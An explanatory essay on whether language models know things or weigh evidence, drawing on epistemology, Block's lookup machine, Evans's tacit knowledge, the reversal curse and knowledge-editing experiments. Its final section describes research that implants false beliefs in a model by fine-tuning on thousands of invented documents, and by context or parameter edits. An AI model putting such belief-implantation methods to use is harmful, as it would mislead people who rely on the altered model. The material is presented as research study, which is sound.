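# Can a language model know things or evaluate evidence?

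## What would it mean for a language model to know something or evaluate evidence?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, producing a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Language models answer many factual questions correctly, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether they know what they state, and about whether they can evaluate evidence or only reproduce responses fixed by their training. For *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Asked whether language models know things in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Some of this disagreement is about the word "know",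 since the two groups also preferred somewhat different definitions of it.

### One right answer

Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals. The model answered yes, which is right. Several quite different things could lie behind that answer:

- The training text may have contained the sentence "the platypus is a mammal" so often that the model reproduces it, with no link to anything else about platypuses.
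- The model may have inferred the answer from other facts, for instance that platypuses have fur and that furry animals are mammals.
- In another conversation, the user might have pasted in an encyclopedia article about platypuses, and the model might have taken the answer from there.
- The "yes" may be a guess. A yes-or-no question gives a guesser a fair chance.

The answer looks the same in all four cases, but follow-up questions reveal a little more. The same model answered that platypuses have fur, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do lay eggs. Taken strictly, the last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, which contradicts the model's correct answer that they are. Plenty of people would give the same set of answers, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly every mammal. Whether this inconsistency counts against the model knowing that platypuses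 are mammals depends on what one thinks knowledge requires.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", for example, "be" should get a high probability. The software running the model then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Fierro and colleagues always took the most probable token. Chatbots often pick tokens at random instead, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

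Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes step by step. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the same wherever the token appears. The numbers then pass through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's numbers with information from other tokens, drawing more from the more relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention adds information from "class" to the numbers for "it". By the last layer, the numbers reflect the whole passage, and the model uses them to compute the next-token probabilities.

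What each layer computes depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in text from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in total. A loss function scores each prediction, usually by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on examples of good responses, and after that on human rankings of its responses, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

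In ordinary use, the parameters no longer change, but the context changes from one conversation to the next. The context is the text the model reads when it answers, including instructions, earlier messages, documents and its own output so far. If a user asks for the capital of Germany and the context holds nothing about it, the content of the answer has to come from the parameters. It has to come from the context when a user pastes in a private memo and asks what it proposes. For the platypus question, the content could come from either.

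A model needs its parameters to read the context, so the two sources never work separately. One can still test which of them a given answer depends on by making them disagree. For example, one can add a document that calls the platypus a bird to the context and ask again. If the answer switches to "no", it depended on the document, and if it stays at "yes", it depended on the parameters. Neither result is automatically the sensible one, since a careful reader would distrust such a document. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing an answer that comes from the parameters to the training text that contains the claim, and then checking whether the model distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable. For an answer that comes from a trusted document in the context, they would want evidence from the model's internal workings that it used the document.

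Many recent models also produce written reasoning before the final answer. This text becomes part of the context as the model generates it, so later tokens can depend on earlier steps, and the model can solve problems that are too long for a single pass through its layers. Written reasoning may not be an accurate record of why the model gave its answer. Millière and Buckner report that in some experiments the logical validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and models did well even after training on nonsensical steps.

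A training objective explains what shaped a system but leaves open what procedures the system learned. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and therefore cannot know or reason. They are just as wary of treating a high test score as proof of ability, since a model may answer correctly only because the test questions were in its training text or because some superficial pattern correlates with the correct answers.

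### Three accounts of knowledge

Philosophers mostly discuss knowledge of propositions, such as knowing that the platypus is a mammal. On the traditional account, a person knows a proposition if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, and requiring it excludes lucky guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of William, who flips a coin and is confident for no reason that it will land tails. It does land tails, but he did not know it would.

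Few philosophers now think these three conditions are enough. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and finds real water under a rock. The traveller's belief was reasonable given what he saw, but it was true only by luck. Edmund Gettier published two cases of this kind in 1963, and philosophers have been trying to repair the account ever since.

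Reliabilists replace justification with reliability, so a true belief counts as knowledge if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. The believer need not be able to explain or defend the belief. Fred Dretske liked this because it allows a frog or a dog to know things. The account has trouble with luck too. Suppose a driver passes through a county full of fake barn fronts that look real from the road, and he happens to look at the only genuine barn. His eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows he is looking at a barn.

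The tracking account, which Robert Nozick defended in 1981, adds the condition that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false. This explains why the traveller who sees the mirage does not know there is water, since he would have believed it even without the hidden water. Most philosophers nevertheless reject the condition as a requirement on knowledge. It implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because such a victim would also believe he was not one. Versions of the idea survive, such as Ernest Sosa's proposal that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.

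All three accounts assume that the knower has beliefs, but it is disputed whether language models do. As a stand-in for belief, Fierro and colleagues use high confidence in a proposition compared with its alternatives. The comparison is essential because a model may assign a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence, true or false. For the platypus question, this means comparing the probability of "yes" with that of "no".

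### What counts as evidence

Evidence is whatever can make a difference to what it is reasonable to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) also gives a definition in terms of probability. Write $H$ for a claim and $E$ for a possible piece of evidence. Then $E$ is evidence for $H$ if and only if

$$P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

$E$ is evidence for a claim if the claim is more probable given $E$ than without it. If $E$ makes the claim less probable, it is evidence against the claim. Koplik spots, small marks inside the mouth, are evidence of measles in this sense. Peter Achinstein objected that news of a champion swimmer going for a swim slightly raises the probability that he has just drowned, yet hardly anyone would call it evidence of drowning. The definition still works well enough for most purposes.

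A sign can be reliable but useless to someone who doesn't know what it indicates. Someone who has never heard of Koplik spots can see them in a child's mouth and have no reason to suspect measles. Using evidence takes background knowledge and attention to everything else one has learned. If a man tells you his name is Fritz, you have good reason to believe it. If you then learn that he lies compulsively, his word no longer supports the claim, and if a trustworthy friend tells you the man's name is Leopold, you have evidence against it. Someone who evaluates evidence well has to respond to both kinds of new information.

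Someone can have good evidence for a belief but hold it for another reason. *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it. She then sees a black cat cross the street and superstitiously concludes that the neighbourhood is dangerous. Her evidence supports this belief but isn't why she holds it. Philosophers call the missing connection the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it.

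A person can also cite good evidence without basing her belief on it. If someone asked Ingrid to defend her view, she might recite the crime figures she had ignored, even though they played no part in forming her belief. Philosophers disagree about what basing consists of, and *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) sets out the main proposals. On a causal account, the reason has to cause the belief, though a reason can sometimes cause a belief in such a roundabout way that the belief is not based on it. On a dispositional account, a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. Other philosophers appeal to whether the reason seems good to the believer, or to what the person would offer in defence if asked.

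These distinctions apply fairly directly to language models. A model has a piece of evidence when the evidence is in its context, and it cites the evidence when its answer mentions it. A researcher can test whether the evidence affected the answer by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes as it should. This counterfactual test is close to the dispositional account, and it doesn't require trusting the model's own explanation.

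### How far evidence should move confidence

Knowing that evidence supports a claim does not tell anyone how much more confident to be. Bayesians, as Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, explains, represent degrees of belief as probabilities and judge whether they are rational by whether they follow certain rules. The rule for new evidence is Bayes' rule:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

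Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the confidence in the claim before the evidence, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, the confidence after it. The formula also uses the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Take a clinic where a fifth of the feverish children have measles, so the prior is 0.2. Suppose that a certain rash appears in 80% of the children with measles and in 20% of the others (the figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy). A child comes in with the rash. The posterior is

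$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.32} = 0.5$$

Counting children gives the same result. Of 100 feverish children, 20 have measles, and 16 of those have the rash. Of the other 80, 16 also have the rash. So half of the 32 children with the rash have measles. Measles was uncommon to begin with, so the figure is lower than people often expect from a rash that is four times as common in children with measles.

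Evidence should change confidence according to how much more likely it is if the child has measles than if not. For the rash, that ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. The odds on measles start at 1 to 4, so multiplying by 4 makes them even. A second sign of the same strength would bring the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, provided that it was independent of the rash once we know whether the child has measles. A second nurse copying "rash" from the first nurse's notes would add nothing. The absence of the rash would lower the probability from 0.2 to about 0.06. A fact that is equally likely whether or not the child has measles has a ratio of 1 and should leave confidence unchanged, although *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered language models' confidence.

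Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. A doctor who started at 0.5 would reach 0.8 after seeing the same rash, and on the Bayesian view she and a colleague who started at 0.2 can both be reasonable. So a test of whether a model updates properly has to measure how far its confidence moves from where it began.

### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose that a language model reads the record of a child with the rash and several other signs of measles, and answers "measles". We can check whether the answer is right by comparing it with the child's actual illness. We can test whether it depends on the evidence by removing the signs from the record and asking again. A single case can't show whether the model can tell how reliable it is, so we have to collect many answers and check their calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

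A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. A model that answers "measles" for every feverish child will sometimes be right, but editing the record will not change its answer. A model that follows the record faithfully will be wrong whenever the record is misleading, as any careful reasoner can be. Someone can also be reliable without being aware of it, as Colin Radford showed in 1966 with an imaginary man called Albert who takes a quiz on English history. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died and gets most of the other questions right, because he once learned the material and has retained it.

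## What separates conceptual knowledge from a store of responses?

Conceptual knowledge consists of reusable parts, so learning or changing one part changes every answer that depends on it. For example, someone who knows that platypuses are mammals and learns that mammals have three small bones in the middle ear can conclude that platypuses have them too. A stored response is an output tied to a particular input, and it shares no structure with the answers to related questions. Someone who has only memorised "yes" as the reply to "Are platypuses mammals?" can't conclude anything about platypuses from the fact about ear bones.

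Both people give the same answer to the original question. We could soon tell them apart by asking more questions, but it is less clear that this would expose a system with a large enough store of responses.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block objected that judges are too easy to fool. His example was a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. Anyone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

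Block therefore considered a stricter definition that does without the judge. On this definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. He then described a machine that would have this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence:

1. Limit the conversation to an hour. English has finitely many words and people type at a finite speed, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
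2. A team of programmers lists every possible conversation in which one side's contributions are all sensible. To keep that side coherent, they might give the replies that a particular person would give, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
3. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence.
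4. The interrogator types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Follow-up questions would not expose this machine, because the list covers whatever the interrogator might ask. It would even pass a counterfactual test. If the interrogator described a feverish child with a rash, the list would contain a suitable diagnosis, and it would contain a different one for the same child without the rash. Yet all the machine does is match text against a list. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that if it made a clever pun, the credit would belong to whichever programmer thought of it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. (The better-known Chinese room argument, which Searle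 (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, put forward, is about whether manipulating symbols can give them meaning, rather than how a system stores its answers.)

Block rejected the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the solutions it found would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents worked hard to produce it. He also denied that a system must work as people do to be intelligent. His argument excludes only one sort of process, so Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could still be intelligent.

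Another reply is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", because we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. He answered with the story of Jones, who does brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by secretly copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Most people would stop admiring Jones once they learned this, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

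Block considered the machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because people wrote its lines. He added that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident. Language models therefore don't escape the argument merely because nobody writes their replies in advance. Block admitted that he could not say much about the richer processing that intelligence requires, beyond suggesting that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

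### How large the table would have to be

Nobody could build Block's machine. He cited an estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposed for the sake of argument that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

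The same calculation works for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

A model with a trillion parameters would have one parameter for every $10^{82}$ of these 20-token strings. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{50}$ made sense, $10^{44}$ would remain, and 20 tokens is only about a sentence. So a language model cannot have a separate entry for every text it might have to continue. It has to use the same parameters for many different inputs.

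Block answered the size objection by saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This seems right, but it limits what we can conclude about real systems. We can conclude that good conversation does not guarantee intelligence, but not that any actual system which converses well is likely to be looking up its replies. Given the arithmetic, a language model cannot be doing so for every input.

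A language model could lack concepts even if it doesn't store a complete table of responses. Weizenbaum's program could respond to any sentence because it fell back on stock replies when it found no keyword. Block suggested that a machine with a fairly small set of stored conversations and a collection of such tricks might do as well as most people in a long test, since people misread things and get bored. A language model could likewise combine stored responses to common questions with superficial patterns for everything else.

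Block also imagined a computer that predicts what you will type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. The computer reuses the same equations and needs no list of conversations. He thought this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, although he said he had given only part of an argument for this. If he is right, even a system that works from a few general rules may lack the relevant concepts.

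### Evans's hundred sentences

One way to test whether a system's knowledge has reusable parts is to look at which of its answers change together. The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed such a test in a 1981 paper. He wanted to know what it could mean to say that people know rules of their language that they cannot state. The essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his example and the debate that followed.

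If a language has ten names and ten predicates, and any name can go with any predicate, it has 100 sentences, such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". Suppose Anna has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately, while Ben has learned the names, the predicates and a rule for combining them. Both understand all 100 sentences, so an examiner who tested them on every one would find no difference.

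The difference between Ben and Anna appears when they learn or forget something. If Ben forgets what "bald" means, he no longer understands ten sentences, one for each name. Anna memorised the meaning of each sentence separately, so she can forget one that contains "bald" and still understand the other nine. If Ben learns an eleventh name, he immediately understands ten new sentences, while Anna has to memorise ten more meanings.

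In general, for a language with $n$ names and $m$ predicates, Anna must learn $nm$ items, while Ben needs only $n + m$ components and the rule. With a thousand of each, Anna must learn a million items and Ben two thousand components plus the rule. So the larger the language, the harder it is to explain someone's fluency as the result of memorizing a list.

Evans described Ben's knowledge as a set of dispositions, one for each name and predicate. These are more than patterns in what Ben says. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, on this proposal, a good theory of what a speaker knows has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that produce those dispositions. Forgetting and learning are evidence about that structure.

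Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea, noticed that the evidence could mislead. A speaker might memorise all 100 meanings separately, like Anna, but store them in a ten-by-ten grid of cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells need nutrients, and a single failure in the supply kills a whole row or column. If the column for "bald" dies, this speaker loses the same ten sentences that Ben would lose. The losses have a common cause, but it has nothing to do with the information the cells store about baldness.

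Davies's solution was to look at revision as well as loss. Suppose both speakers learn that "bald" really means "tall". Ben changes one component, and this changes how he interprets ten sentences. The speaker with the grid has to rewrite ten cells, because nothing links the meanings stored in them. Revision can also show whether the combining rule is a separate component. Ben could replace his one rule, but a speaker who had learned a separate version of the rule with each predicate would have to change all ten predicates.

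Not everyone thinks this settles the matter. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the possibility of inventing a counterpart of the nutrient story for revision. Wright objected that the shared structure might track words rather than their meanings. Weizenbaum's program illustrates this worry. Deleting its rule for "father" would change its replies to many different sentences together, yet the program has no concept of a father.

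### Applying Davies's account to language models

Davies used the term "tacit knowledge" for something between a rule written out in a system's database and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies his account to language models. Consider a network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with the name of the right city. It answers "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and to "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". For the network to have tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, it has to meet three conditions:

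- **Semantic description.** Its inputs and outputs must represent something. Here they are about a tower and a city.
- **Causal systematicity.** A single mechanism inside the network must help to produce "Paris" from all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each prompt would have a separate mechanism for each.
- **Syntactic structure.** The network's representations of those prompts must have some property in common that brings the shared mechanism into play.

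Causal systematicity is the most important of these, and researchers can test it by intervening on the network. Changing the shared mechanism should change the answers to all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, whereas if the network had memorised an answer to each prompt separately, changing one answer would leave the others unchanged. Researchers have since tried this on real language models by editing individual facts.

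The shared mechanism also has to correspond to the meaning of the inputs, not to something that merely accompanies it. Budding describes an image classifier whose correct labels for pictures of horses had a common cause, but that cause was the same watermark appearing on all the horse pictures in its data. A similar flaw in a language model could be just as hard to spot from its answers if the test questions resembled the training text.

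Davies himself thought that neural networks could not meet the condition on syntactic structure. A network's representation of a word varies with the words around it, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee" may produce patterns of activity that have no property exactly in common. Without a common property, there may be no common mechanism for processing them. Budding replies that an exact match is unnecessary. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and this similarity could be enough for the same mechanism to process related inputs.

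If this reply is right, a language model could have tacit knowledge, but it doesn't follow that any particular model does. Two inputs can start out close together and still be processed differently. Budding accepts that it is difficult to confirm directly that a model processes two inputs in the same way, and relies on indirect evidence from interventions.

### A parrot that says "red"

Evans did not think Ben's tacit knowledge was knowledge or belief in the ordinary sense. He compared it with the state of a rat that avoids a certain food after being sickened by it. The rat can use its "belief" that the food is poisonous only to avoid the food. As Wright retells the example, a person who believes a food is poisonous can keep it away from her family, take tiny doses to build up resistance, or feed it to an enemy. She can combine the belief with anything else she believes or wants. Ben's tacit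 grasp of the combining rule is more like the rat's state, since he uses it only to speak and to understand others.

For Robert Brandom, using a belief in further reasoning is central to having concepts at all. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, he gives the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any human observer, but a thermostat responds just as dependably to the cold, and iron responds to damp air by rusting. Brandom asks what a person who reports that something is red has that the parrot, the thermostat and the iron lack.

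His answer comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A person who understands "red" knows that whatever is scarlet is red, that whatever is red is coloured, and that something red all over is not green. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as following from, supporting, or ruling out anything else. For Sellars and Brandom, grasping a concept means being able to tell, in practice, what follows from applying it and what it follows from. On this view, nobody can have just one concept, because understanding "red" takes some understanding of "coloured" and "green".

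Most of the inferences involved don't rely on formal logic. The inference from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" is good because of what "west" and "east" mean. Similarly, someone who sees lightning can expect thunder. Brandom, following Sellars, calls these material inferences and thinks that accepting them is part of understanding the words.

A language model trained only on text is almost the reverse of the parrot. It has never seen anything red, but its training text is full of sentences about what red things are like and what they are not. Its lack of sight need not rule out conceptual knowledge on Brandom's account, because he allows for theoretical concepts that people use only in inference. But reciting inferences isn't enough, because a better-trained parrot could learn to say "Red things are coloured" as one more sound.

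### What would count as evidence about a language model

Suppose a language model correctly says that platypuses are mammals. On Block's view, we should find out what process produced the answer. If the model had only matched the question to a memorised sentence, the answer would be no evidence of understanding. Finding a more complicated process would remove this objection but would not establish that the model understands anything, because Block does not say which processes are rich enough to count as understanding.

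Evans and Davies give researchers something more definite to look for. They could alter whatever inside the model represents platypuses as mammals, so that it treats them as birds, and then ask the question in several other ways. If the answers all changed together, this would suggest that they depend on a shared component. If only the answer to the original wording changed, it would look more like a stored response. Doing this properly requires access to the model's parameters, but teaching the model something new and checking what else changes gives weaker evidence of the same kind.

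For Brandom, the evidence would be in what the model infers. It should accept that platypuses are vertebrates and reject the claim that they are reptiles. It should also respond in the same way to statements that support the same inferences. Brandom takes an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that "The Greeks beat the Persians at Plataea" and "The Persians were beaten by the Greeks at Plataea" have the same conceptual content because the same conclusions follow from both. A model that drew a conclusion from one sentence but not the other would not have fully grasped that content.

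These tests could give different results. A model that had memorised all the right inferences about platypuses separately would do well on Brandom's test and badly on Davies's. Block's machine could also produce faultless inferences, provided its programmers were good at drawing them. Conversely, Ben has exactly the components Evans was looking for, but nothing in the example requires him to infer anything from "John is bald".

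Combining the tests therefore makes sense. One could tell a model that an invented animal is a close relative of the platypus, then ask whether the animal is likely to have fur. The model cannot have memorised an answer about an animal invented for the test. If editing what the model has learned about platypuses then changed its answer about the new animal as well, that would be evidence that the inference uses the same component as its answers about platypuses. Neither a correct answer about the new animal nor a change after the edit would prove that the model has the concept in every sense that philosophers care about, but a store of separate responses would be a poor explanation of both results together.

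### Rote knowledge in people

People also learn much by rote, including historical dates, telephone numbers and song lyrics. If relying on stored responses rules out conceptual knowledge in a language model, it might seem to rule it out in people too. Block, whose imagined machine searches a list of conversations, considered a version of this objection in which humans turn out to work the same way. He agreed that human thought is probably more mechanical than people like to believe, but he thought the psychological evidence counted overwhelmingly against our being anything like his machine.

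This is a good reply to the suggestion that people have only stored responses, but it is less helpful against the more plausible suggestion that people and language models both have a mixture of stored responses and conceptual knowledge. A speaker might have learned some of Evans's sentences as whole phrases and worked out the others from their parts. If the meaning of "bald" changed, perhaps seven of the ten sentences would change with it. The difference between Anna and Ben would then be one of degree, and researchers could measure it by how many related answers change together.

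Something learned by rote can also become a reusable part. Children memorise the products from $1 \times 1$ to $10 \times 10$, a table of 100 separate entries much like Anna's, and then use them to multiply numbers they have never multiplied before. A child who has wrongly memorised $7 \times 8$ as 54 will work out $17 \times 8$ as 134 instead of 136, and will make similar mistakes wherever $7 \times 8$ comes up. Correcting that one entry would correct all of these mistakes.

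Having memorised the capital of France doesn't count against a language model, since people have to memorise it too. It would matter if the model's answer to "What is the capital of France?" had no connection with its answer to "Which country is Paris the capital of?" A model could have connected knowledge of geography but only isolated responses about the dates of minor battles, as many people do, so researchers would have to test different subjects separately.

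## Are facts in language models connected or stored separately?

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?", but a language model that learns the same fact in training may only be able to answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" Researchers find such gaps by teaching a model a fact, or changing something inside it, and checking which other answers change. They have also used this method to find facts that share parts of a model, so the answer varies between models and even between facts in the same model.

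### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on facts about celebrities they had invented so that no model could have read about them before. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. The researchers wrote 30 facts with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They worded each fact in 30 ways.

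When facts were stated with the description first, GPT-3 gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time and the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. When facts were stated with the name first, its accuracy was 50% when asked for the description and 0% when asked for the name.

The questions used different wording from the training sentences, so GPT-3 had learned more than fixed strings of words. But when researchers asked the reverse question, who directed "A Journey Through Time", GPT-3 gave Daphne Barrington's name no higher a probability than the name of another invented celebrity picked at random. Berglund and colleagues tried different model sizes, more data and extra facts stated in both orders, but none of these helped.

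GPT-4 showed a similar gap with facts about real people. It correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time. When given the names of those parents and asked for their famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked for her son. This result is less conclusive because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. However, Meta's Llama-1 models had the same gap without such training.

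The problem goes away when the fact is in the context. If the text GPT-4 is reading states who Tom Cruise's mother is, GPT-4 correctly says who her son is. So it can make the inference from text in its context, but it does not learn the reversed fact from training on the sentence.

Later work suggests that the gap depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model with a different training objective. On one reversal task, GLM reached about 80% and Llama 0%. Changing the fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. For *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the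 same amount of computation. Adding more ordinary text may not be enough, because most facts are rare even in trillions of words, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

### Changing a fact inside the model

Davies proposed looking for a shared component by revising one thing and seeing how many answers change. Kevin Meng and colleagues did something similar in 2022 with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Budding bases her case for tacit knowledge in language models on their results.

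They first looked for where the model stores a fact. The model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". They corrupted the numbers passing through its layers until it no longer did so, then restored the original numbers a few at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. The ones that mattered were in the middle layers, in a component that seems to work as a kind of lookup, taking in the representation of the Eiffel Tower and producing properties of the tower. They then changed this component's parameters so that the same representation led to "Rome".

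After such an edit, the model usually gave the new answer even when the question was reworded, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. When an edit changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding concludes that the prompts share a mechanism, which is Davies's main requirement for tacit knowledge.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to other wordings, and some changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits in the places the search had picked out. So the search may not reliably find where the model stores a fact, or the model may store it across several layers. The results also come from an early model. Budding thinks newer models probably have tacit knowledge too,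 since they perform better, but a model could perform better without storing facts in a more connected way.

Rewording the question is also a fairly easy test. If the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome, it would be in Italy too, and a model that had really absorbed the change should say so. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested consequences of this kind. In one of their examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. They would then check whether the model:

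- lists Prince as a sibling of Nicholas;
- gives Nicholas's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does;
- names Nicholas as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince;
- names Nicholas when the question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson";
- still lists Prince's sister, Tyka Nelson;
- still gives the right name for Prince's mother.

Cohen and colleagues applied three editing methods, including the one from the Eiffel Tower experiment, to models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that worked on the fact itself, and asked only follow-up questions that the model could answer before the edit. Average accuracy on these questions was still only 38% to 66%. When questions used another name for the same person, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. In GPT-2, a small early model, the three methods averaged between 27% and 39% on logical consequences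 and between 14% and 39% on questions that took two steps.

The edited models only partly resembled Anna, who memorised Evans's sentences one by one. Her other answers would have stayed the same, but the models' answers often changed. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from an edited Llama model, and only 20.5% were the old answer. In 45% the model wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. The sample seems to have included questions whose answers should not have changed, so it is only a rough guide to how often old answers survived. The edits also damaged facts they should have left alone. In GPT-2, only 34% to 39% of answers about things like Prince's mother were still right.

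These failures may therefore result as much from crude editing as from disconnected facts. An edit that disturbs related answers without correcting them is poor evidence that the model stores those answers separately. Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the parameters unchanged and adding a sentence beginning "Imagine that" to the context. On average, Llama scored 29 points higher this way than after an edit to its parameters. Researchers are still trying to make edits carry over to related facts, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

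### Training on thousands of documents

People usually learn important things by hearing about them in different settings, along with the reasons for them and what follows from them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a model a false belief in a similar way, and compared this with simpler methods. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

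For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then tried to get the model to accept the claim in three ways. They put a persuasive text in the context, edited the parameters directly with a newer method called AlphaEdit, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

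The researchers tested the model on tasks that never mentioned the claim. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. Models that had the claim in their context or had been trained on the documents generally used it in these tasks. Directly edited models generally did not, though the edit often implanted one particular aspect of the claim.

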